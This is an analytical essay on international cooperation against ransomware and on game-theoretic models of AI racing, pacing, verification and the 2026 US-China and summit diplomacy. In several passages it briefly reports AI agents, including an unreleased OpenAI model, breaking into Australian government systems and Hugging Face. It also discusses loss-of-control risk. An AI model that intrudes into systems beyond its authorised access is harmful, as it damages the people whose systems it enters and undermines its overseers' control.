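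Other countries may benefit from the pressure Australia has already applied. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon as saying that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Once a company has built a system for detecting such intrusions, it can warn a second country with little extra work. Both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome a reporting law.

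The United States was better placed to require prompt warnings because OpenAI is subject to its laws. It did not do so, but free-riding is a weak explanation, because a reporting law would have protected Americans too. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, an American company, in July. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September gives Australia no right to a warning.

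### Treaties and a coalition

The oldest treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Members must make hacking a crime, preserve electronic evidence when another member asks for it, and keep a contact point open at all hours. About 80 states have joined, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria. The convention works partly as a club good, since members can get evidence from one another faster than through ordinary diplomatic channels. This attracts governments that want to catch criminals but has little appeal for those that would rather not receive the requests. Russia never joined, and its officials objected that the convention lets foreign police obtain some data stored in a country without its government's permission.

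In 2015, six years before the Colonial Pipeline attack, experts from 20 governments, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. The agreement has no penalty for states that break it.

In October 2021 the United States brought together more than 30 countries, without inviting Russia, in what became the International Counter Ransomware Initiative. By 2024 it had 68 members, which share information about attacks, help one another respond and train police in countries that need it. This helps states that lack capacity, but the initiative cannot compel a state outside it to arrest attackers whom that state tolerates.

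Its members have also tried to reduce the attackers' income. A victim that pays a ransom may recover its files but helps finance attacks on others. Every potential victim would be better off if none paid, yet each may want to pay once its files are locked, so paying ransoms is another prisoner's dilemma. In 2023 members of the initiative declared that central governments should not pay. The declaration is not binding and does not cover companies, although many victims are companies.

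The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian proposal. In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on it, and most Western governments were opposed. Five years later the Assembly adopted the text without a vote. At a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, the convention gained 72 signatories, including Russia, China, Britain and the European Union, but not the United States. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it, and no state had ratified it by the end of the ceremony.

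Human rights groups and technology companies have criticised the convention. It requires members to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Some governments punish same-sex relationships or criticism of their leaders that severely. Security researchers also fear prosecution, because they often enter systems without permission to find flaws. Supporters answer that a state may refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, but this protects people only if the state wants to refuse.

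The convention would be most valuable if it brought in states that host attackers. A member that will not extradite its own citizens must submit their case to its own prosecutors if another member asks. If Russia ratifies the convention and then prosecutes people who have attacked only foreigners, critics will have to concede that the convention has achieved something. But Russia may use it mainly to request data about its opponents abroad, in which case it will have benefited from joining without changing how it treats criminals.

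### A state whose criminals spare its own citizens

A government that tolerates hackers who attack other countries will usually say that it cannot find them. Its record against hackers who attack domestic targets is a good check on that claim. If its police regularly catch hackers who rob local banks but never those who rob foreign ones, lack of capacity is not the main obstacle. If they rarely catch either, other states should provide investigators and equipment before imposing any penalty.

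Foreign governments can learn more about a government's motives by making it an offer. Suppose they cannot tell whether it is indifferent to the attacks, and needs more than 4 to act, or also gains from a rival's losses, and needs more than 7. They could offer a package worth 5, made up of police funding and something else the government wants, on condition that it prosecutes named suspects. An indifferent government should accept, because it would gain 1. A government that gains from the attacks would lose 2 by prosecuting, so it should refuse, or take the money and let the cases fail. The victims would risk at most 5 and could save 100.

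If a state can police attackers but does so only selectively, and it also refuses a fair offer, that is strong evidence that it gains from the attacks. By this standard, Russia has been closer to gaining from the attacks than to being indifferent to them since 2022. It showed that it could arrest a group when it had a reason to, and it stopped cooperating once the main victims were countries supporting Ukraine. Its officials may get little from the criminals directly, but they gain if the attacks weaken governments they regard as enemies, and they can still trade arrests for something later.

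Other states can do a good deal without such a government's help. In February 2024 police from about ten countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware groups. Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments fell by about 35% that year, to roughly $814 million, and cited police action as one reason. The group later resumed its attacks, and the Russian citizen whom American prosecutors named as its leader remained free.

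## Judging restraint between the states that lead in AI

A government that pays for a police operation against ransomware loses the money it spends. A government that slows down its own AI companies may also fall behind a rival that doesn't. In the 20-state game, a state that contributed gave up 1 whatever the others did. Between rivals in AI, a state that slows down may lose little if its rival does too, but a great deal if it slows down alone.

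Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing that competition leads developers to skimp on safety, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make this worse. In 2024 Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined how developers' incomplete information about one another's capabilities affects their investment in safety. In the 2016 model each developer chooses once, so nobody can respond when a rival speeds up. Newer work drops that assumption and reaches more hopeful results.

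### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. They suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the firms pause above the threshold, the hazard lasts until safety catches up, because their existing systems are still dangerous.

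A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. If both firms race side by side, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, advancing only as fast as the safety threshold, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β) and there is no risk.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. With a discount rate of r, each firm values the two futures at the following multiples of its starting profit:

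Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is at least as good as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Here λ is the risk that the firms avoid by pacing, and (1 − g)(α − β) is the growth they give up. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, the cutoff is 0.05 per unit of time. If time is measured in years, that is just under a 5% chance of disaster each year.

Firms may still race after passing this cutoff, because the condition compares both firms pacing with both racing, and neither firm can bring about either outcome alone. If α is 0.30, β is 0.20, r is 0.20 and the hazard is 0.10, each firm gets 6.7 times its starting yearly profit when both pace and 5.0 times when both race. A firm that paces while its rival always races gets only 2.9 times. It falls behind without making anyone safer, since the hazard depends on the more capable firm. A firm therefore does better to race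 if its rival is sure to race.

Both firms racing is an equilibrium unless the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here. Above that level, a firm slightly ahead gains by slowing to the threshold even if its rival never slows down. Until the rival catches up, the leader alone determines whether there is any danger, and that period of safety is worth more to it than the growth it gives up.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
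|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.7 | 7.7 | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Either |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Either |
| 0.20 | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

In the middle range the firms have an assurance problem.

Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that has fallen behind races until it draws level, and then both firms pace again. Because this response to a breach is temporary, it partly answers Barrett's objection that states will renegotiate rather than carry out a lasting punishment. But it requires the leader to let the follower catch up. A company may accept that for the sake of future profits, while a government that sees parity with its rival as a threat to its security may not.

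Restraint can also come too late. With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.10, two evenly matched firms prefer to keep racing if safety would need more than about 2.3 years to catch up with them. A pause that long would sacrifice too much growth, and the danger would continue until safety caught up.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.10 would be enough to rule out perpetual racing. Governments could improve the prospects for restraint by paying for safety research, although the model does not let them raise g this way. The effect is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance from the threshold. In that case, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

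### Hidden progress

Pacing works in this model because each firm sees a breach at once and can respond. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed period, until it deploys the new system. A firm that breaks the pace can use that period to build a lead, which it keeps even if its rival then finds out and starts racing.

In the example with a hazard of 0.10, a firm gains by cheating only if it can hide its progress for more than about four years. If the hazard is 0.06, just above the lower cutoff, hiding it for about eight months is enough. If the hazard is 0.15 or more, joint pacing can survive any delay in detection. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that quick detection is most valuable when the danger only slightly exceeds the gain from racing.

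The OpenAI model that broke into Australia's Medicare website was unreleased and still being tested. This suggests that a system can create risk before its developer deploys it, contrary to what Fudenberg and Koh assume. Developing a system in secret can therefore be dangerous in itself, as well as a tempting way to cheat.

Their finding that secrecy harms restraint is compatible with the earlier one that knowing about a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous. The effect of the information depends on what a developer can do with it. In a contest with one decision, learning that a rival is close gives a developer a reason to cut corners. When the contest continues, a developer that sees a rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up. Governments would therefore benefit most from information that shows whether the other side is keeping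 to a limit, without showing exactly how capable its best system is.

### Four strategic situations

Roussel and colleagues model two governments that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant field) or to pause for as much safety as possible. One of them eventually wins, safely or not. A state's best choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning matters, how harmful a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the technology is. Different combinations of these factors produce four situations.

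| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth the risk |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it were sure of the other |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival's victory outweighs fear of catastrophe, especially when the states are nearly level |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it |

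The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The paper's more modest argument is that a pause can serve a state's own interest, but only if the state thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with losing.

Let a safe victory be worth 1, a safe defeat 0, and a catastrophe −C. If the states are level and fairly confident that they can build superintelligence, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give preemption when C is below 1.6, trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and safe harmony when it is above 8.9. These figures depend on their assumption of a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins.

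The 15% is a judgment. Roussel and colleagues point to a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction. They also cite an earlier survey in which the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%, and say that typical forecasts of extinction alone are around 5%. None of these numbers measures how much risk a race would add compared with a pause. The model also assumes that a state completely removes its own risk by pausing.

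The table recalculates the thresholds for two evenly matched states under different assumptions. In the original model, a state that takes less risk also gains less speed, so lowering the risk to 5% shrinks the racer's head start over a rival that pauses.

| Assumption | C above which a state pauses if its rival does | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
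| 15% risk, but a safe defeat is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 5% risk, with a smaller head start | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 5% risk, with the original head start | 6.8 | 32 |

If racing is much less risky than Roussel and colleagues assume but just as fast, a government must fear catastrophe far more before it will pause. If losing is less bad, as in the second row, a government will pause more readily. Limiting what the winner can do to the loser may therefore help as much as persuading governments that AI is dangerous.

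Both models have a range in which restraint and racing are each stable, but they differ on what sustains restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states decide once and have to trust each other beforehand. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need less trust because they can watch each other and respond. A firm that falls behind in that model only earns less, whereas a government may expect the first state to build superintelligence to dominate the rest. In that case, a response after a breach could come too late.

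### Disagreement, domestic interests and other players

In each model, both players have the same estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that one government puts the yearly hazard at 0.10 and the other at 0.03. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the second expects 7.7 from racing and 6.7 from pacing, so it races. The first would prefer joint pacing, but it now expects 5.0 from racing and 2.9 from slowing down alone, so it races too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

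Rival governments may agree more on which dangers exist than on how large they are. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the major powers are converging on four extreme risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. Restraint in development is largely a response to loss of control, which the piece describes as the most debated of the four. Agreement on the list therefore does not show that both governments would accept the sacrifices that restraint requires.

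Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence came from people and organisations linked to the United States. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they gain if officials believe that regulation helps China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, at least judging by what its government does and says in public. If they are right, the United States would give up less by slowing down than either model implies. But a secret programme would be hard to rule out from public behaviour, and China may start racing if it believes the United States already is.

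Company opposition does not fully explain American policy either. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace development so that safety could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. President Trump still resisted, saying a slowdown would help China catch up, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Other firms and investors may have wanted him to refuse, and critics of the proposal warned that intervention could protect the leading companies. But if industry objections were the only obstacle, support from so many of the industry's leaders should have made more difference.

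Governments may also be less patient than the models assume. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration must consider the next election. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patience favours pacing if the hazard grows as developers get further ahead of safety, because the worst danger comes later in the race. A leader who expects to leave office before then has less reason to hold back.

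Additional players probably make restraint harder. Roussel and colleagues expect this based on Armstrong's model, but their own model has only two players. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on the most capable developer, so a third developer matters once it passes the safety threshold. If the two leaders advance at half speed, a developer that is six months behind and advancing at full speed will catch up within a year. If the leaders stop, it will catch up in six months. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore begin without everyone else, but it might not last long without them.

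This assumption about the hazard also affects whether one state's restraint reduces the danger. In the earlier example of three AI programmes, any one of them could reduce the total danger by stopping. If the danger depends only on the most capable system, a state that is behind does not reduce it by stopping. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a weaker developer with poor security can still lose control of a dangerous system.

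The strongest case for racing is that a leader can use its lead to improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay far enough ahead to be able to slow down at the critical moment. Fudenberg and Koh's leader does something similar when it waits at the threshold. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety when the time came. They see little sign that the current administration would do so.

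### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Roussel and colleagues point out that even if both states wanted a pause, it might fail for lack of verification. AI is hard to verify because, as Rendall and colleagues put it, it cannot easily be counted like planes or missiles. Satellite images may show a large data centre, but not what its computers are doing.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) treats verification as checking a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, rather than investigating everything a system can do. The distinction matters for governments that want to confirm a limit without giving away their secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, states could photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of a fixed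 resolution.

Inspecting AI would still be risky for both sides. Inspectors in a data centre could learn what hardware it uses, where that hardware is vulnerable and how guards protect the site. If rivals developed the inspection tools together, one of them might plant a hidden flaw that let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. They also say that methods for verifying how computing power is used are immature and would need to resist physical tampering.

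Even good inspections of computing power might not work forever. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors who monitored only the largest data centres would then miss some of the danger.

Rivals can work on these problems before they agree to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each measured a nuclear test on the other's territory. The experiment helped them agree on how to verify limits on such tests. Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, to be among the less risky areas for cooperation, because neither has to reveal much or make anyone's models more capable.

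Whether a government will fund this research is therefore a useful test of its motives. A government that says it would slow down if it could trust its rival has good reason to want better ways of checking. If it rejects even research that would reveal nothing sensitive, it probably has another reason for racing, such as thinking the danger is low or wanting to keep its lead. Accepting the research is weaker evidence, because a government could use it to delay a decision or to study a rival's methods.

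### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out how to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Both governments would gain from this without having to slow their own AI development.

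Relations then worsened. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, and China called the charge groundless. Twelve days later, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls, the main American means of keeping China behind.

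By 26 September both governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan in a speech on 10 November. Days before the two presidents met again, the channel was not yet operating, and the governments communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026). The two governments also planned to discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems.

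Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to major military operations. The narrower version would allow AI to make many smaller decisions without a human. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken the agreement.

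The reported understanding follows one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither understanding requires a government to limit its AI's capabilities. Both states benefit from avoiding a war that a machine starts by mistake, and each would gain from keeping humans in charge of its nuclear weapons even if its rival did not. Verification matters more for faster battlefield decisions, because a state that keeps humans involved may lose time to one that doesn't.

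The incident channel doesn't require restraint either. A warning helps the country that receives it, and it also helps the sender if it prevents a misunderstanding. The channel could make restraint easier later by giving officials practice in exchanging unwelcome news. But warnings about accidents reveal little about hidden progress, so talks about testing models before release may be more useful for detecting a breach.

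Neither government has moved towards pacing AI development itself. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that it had some bad elements and needed watching. Three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers use remotely. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to The Straits Times, Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that would stop it catching up.

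In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader should be easier to persuade to pause than the laggard. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both pause, it will join once C exceeds 0.4, whereas the laggard needs C to exceed 2.8. The American position does not fit this well. The US government may think catastrophe unlikely, or it may expect China to close the gap during a pause. An offer of a verified slowdown that preserved the American lead would test these explanations better than speeches do. The government should accept the offer if it fears only being overtaken, but would still refuse if it thinks the danger is small. China would probably reject the same offer because it would keep China in second place.

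The public evidence therefore shows cooperation where neither side has to make concessions. It does not show whether the United States and China are in an assurance problem over AI development, because neither has tested the other with an offer of mutual restraint. Their presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A written text on military decisions or a working incident channel would be progress, but not evidence that either country is willing to slow development.

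### States outside the race

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain. If the United States and China slowed down and so prevented a loss of control over AI, these countries would be safer without giving up any progress of their own. This benefit would not by itself make them free-riders, because many could do nothing more to bring about the slowdown. Some would also lose out indirectly, by waiting longer for better medicines or software.

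The safety gained from restraint by the two rivals may be worth more to the world than to the rivals themselves. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model consider only their own profits, and in a numerical example they race whenever the yearly hazard is below 0.05. A hazard of 0.04 could still be far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh say that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers counted losses beyond their own. This gives outside states a reason to press for restraint and, if necessary, to help pay for it.

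Some of them can do more than apply pressure. A country trusted by both sides could supply inspectors or host a laboratory for testing verification tools. Countries that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them could report large shipments. Such a state would be free-riding if it wanted the restraint to succeed and could help without undue burden, but left the work to others.

A state can also profit from other states' restraint, and undermine it, by renting computing power to a company that wants to exceed the agreed pace or by inviting that company to move its researchers and train its next model there. The operator of a data centre might not know what a foreign customer was training. The leading states could test whether the government lacks the capacity to check or wants the income by offering it staff and equipment to check large customers. If it accepted the help but kept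 renting to companies it knew were breaking the limit, the income would be the more likely explanation.

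## Choosing measures to bring in states that stay outside

An outside state is one that has not joined a given agreement or does not apply its rules. For example, a government that rents computing power to developers avoiding another country's limits might refuse to sign an agreement on restraint, or might sign it and never check its data centres. Members can share evidence with an outside state, pay it, offer it technology, penalise it or try to make it liable for any resulting damage. Each measure addresses some reasons for staying out but does little about others.

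| Measure | Most useful against | Least useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Information and persuasion | Indifference that rests on a mistake, and assurance problems | Gain from the danger |
| Money and expertise | Lack of capacity, and indifference | Free-riding by many similar states, which would all wait to be paid |
| Access to technology | Free-riding | Any state that can get the technology elsewhere |
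| Pressure | Free-riding, and gain from the danger if the gain is small | Lack of capacity |
| Liability | Indifference and free-riding | Any state that no court can reach |

### Information and persuasion

In the 1970s Norway and Sweden complained that sulphur from British and continental power stations was acidifying their lakes and killing fish. In 1979 European and North American governments signed a convention that required little more than measuring the pollution and sharing the findings. West Germany had resisted emission limits but changed its position in 1982, after scientists reported widespread damage to German forests. Britain, whose sulphur mostly blew out to sea or onto its neighbours, stayed out of a 1985 protocol that committed 21 states to 30% cuts.

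The evidence persuaded West Germany because it concerned West German trees. The protocol itself may have added little. Its members together cut their emissions by more than half, but the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova concluded in 2005 that the protocol had no discernible effect on those emissions. Most of the states that joined would have made the cuts anyway.

The AI summits that Britain began in 2023 are the main attempt to persuade governments that advanced AI is dangerous.

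| Summit | Supporters of the main text | Who held back | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None of the countries present | Recognition that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
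| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Some of the roughly 118 countries that took part | Wider access to AI |

Support for the summit texts grew as their safety commitments weakened. The Paris text lists safety as one of several desirable qualities (Prime Minister's Office, Canada, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). At New Delhi, governments endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" on security and a non-binding collection of shared tools (Mint, *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations*, 2026). Three more countries joined within days (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The higher total is therefore weak evidence that the summits persuaded outside states to share the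 concerns of 2023.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could hold back AI and objected to ideological interference in how it works, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Britain's government complained that the text had too little practical detail on global governance and too little on national security. A narrower text about weapons and cyberattacks might have satisfied Britain, and it would have removed one American objection. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) explains that some Republicans see "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, partly because official documents have combined catastrophic risks with misinformation and bias.

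But a narrower text would not have dealt with commercial interests. Kraus notes that France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules about 18 months later. In between, the French company Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill it. French officials had plenty of information about the risks, but they now had a national company to protect.

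Governments can also set up bodies that produce evidence. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in 2023, and in November 2024 ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched a network of such institutes in San Francisco. If one institute can repeat another's tests, its government doesn't have to rely on a rival's or a company's claims about a model, which helps with assurance problems. Britain and the United States have since renamed their institutes, and Kraus reports that the American one took on the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The two institutes have continued their technical work and jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. China was not a founding member of the network.

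The United Nations offers wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American diplomats argued that the panel exceeded the UN's proper role. The panel is meant to summarise research without recommending policies, and it does not cover military AI. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, it can only correct mistaken estimates of the danger.

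In September 2026, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reached certain capabilities (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On the same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The 20 governments had described AI systems breaking into real computer networks, and the American government had its own evidence of such incidents, so the disagreement was hardly about the facts.

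### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies, some by video, to sign the Paris call for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the call. Signatories agreed to use the work of the institutes' network to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models for loss of control and for cyber, biological and other weapons risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and to build in ways to interrupt those systems.

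Six governments signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the Canadian government's list in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary took part, but their countries are not on that list, though Global News counts Japan as a supporter. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that China, Google and Meta had not signed.

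Few governments signed the call, but the company signatures can extend its influence to states that have not joined. An American developer, for example, can accept outside testing without waiting for Washington to join. However, companies can have assurance problems too. OpenAI and Anthropic may find it hard to keep burdensome promises if Google and Meta make none.

The Élysée's announcement contained no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, did not object to the text but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about promises that cost a company sales. The promise to publish test results costs less to keep and is easy for outsiders to check. If the public repository still had few entries after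 a year, that would suggest the other promises are unlikely to be kept.

Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. States that do so could still use common reporting formats. Britain's Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and planned to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which would put AI on the agenda of a group that includes China, India and the United States.

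### Money and expertise

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists lost most of their income. The United States, the EU and Japan began paying them to do civilian research. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to consider it. A parallel American programme paid to remove and destroy Soviet weapons, and it worked well while Russia was poor and willing. In 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the arrangement on the old terms. The payments had covered work that Russia could not fund itself, and they became less attractive once the Russian government had the money and wanted fewer foreigners at its military sites.

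Under Security Council Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction, a government that needs help carrying out the resolution can describe what it lacks, and the committee overseeing the resolution passes the request to possible donors. The committee has little money of its own, and donors have struggled to act on requests that were too vague. A state without the staff to carry out the resolution may also lack the staff to write a good application.

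Caribbean governments made better use of the help. The Caribbean Community worked with the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, to appoint a regional coordinator for the resolution, and the programme linked the resolution to port security and smuggling. Customs officers trained to find dangerous chemicals can also find guns, so local officials did not need to share the donors' priorities, as was also the case with smallpox in Ethiopia.

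For AI, countries without an evaluation body are mostly offered material they can download. Britain's institute publishes free software for testing models. The New Delhi summit produced the Trusted AI Commons, which Mint describes as a platform of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. If the Paris signatories keep their word, these countries will also be able to read others' test results. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund for AI in developing countries, but he wants it mainly for skills, data and affordable computing power.

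None of this gives the government an evaluator who will stay in the job or a right to see a model before its release. Most countries could manage without a full institute. A ministry that trusted a foreign institute's results would need a few people who could explain what they meant for local hospitals and laboratories, and a contact point that staff checked every day. Running the contact point isn't trivial, since even Australia was slow to find OpenAI's warning about the Medicare intrusion. Donors could fund both the staff and the contact point in dozens of countries for less than the cost of one large testing institute.

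Payments fail when the recipient takes the money and changes nothing, or when neighbouring states see the payment and stop work they used to do without aid. Donors can reduce the first problem by paying for results, as with DNA screening. The second is harder to avoid among similar states. It is smaller when donors send trainers and equipment instead of money, because a government that already has its own gains little by pretending to need them.

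### Access to technology

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and could expect help with civilian nuclear technology in return. About 190 states joined, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. This reward does not fully explain that outcome, because many members did not want nuclear weapons in the first place.

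It also had drawbacks. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. And in 2008 the countries that supply nuclear technology exempted India, which had tested nuclear bombs and never joined the treaty, from their ban on civilian nuclear trade. This showed other states that a country could stay outside the treaty and still gain access to that trade.

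Both problems apply to AI. Chips and frontier models given as a reward for careful behaviour also increase what the recipient could do if it were careless. And a reward motivates a state only to the extent that it is better than what the state can get elsewhere. Suppose access to American chips and models is worth 3 to a state, and Chinese chips and open-weight models would be worth 2.5. American access then adds only 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 that the free-rider in the 20-state game saves by holding back, so it would not persuade that state. If American and Chinese suppliers imposed the same safety condition, the inducement would be worth the full 3.

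The largest club built around AI technology so far is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. By August 2026 its participants were 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. On 15 November the United States and nine partners (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain) signed its San Francisco Declaration. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

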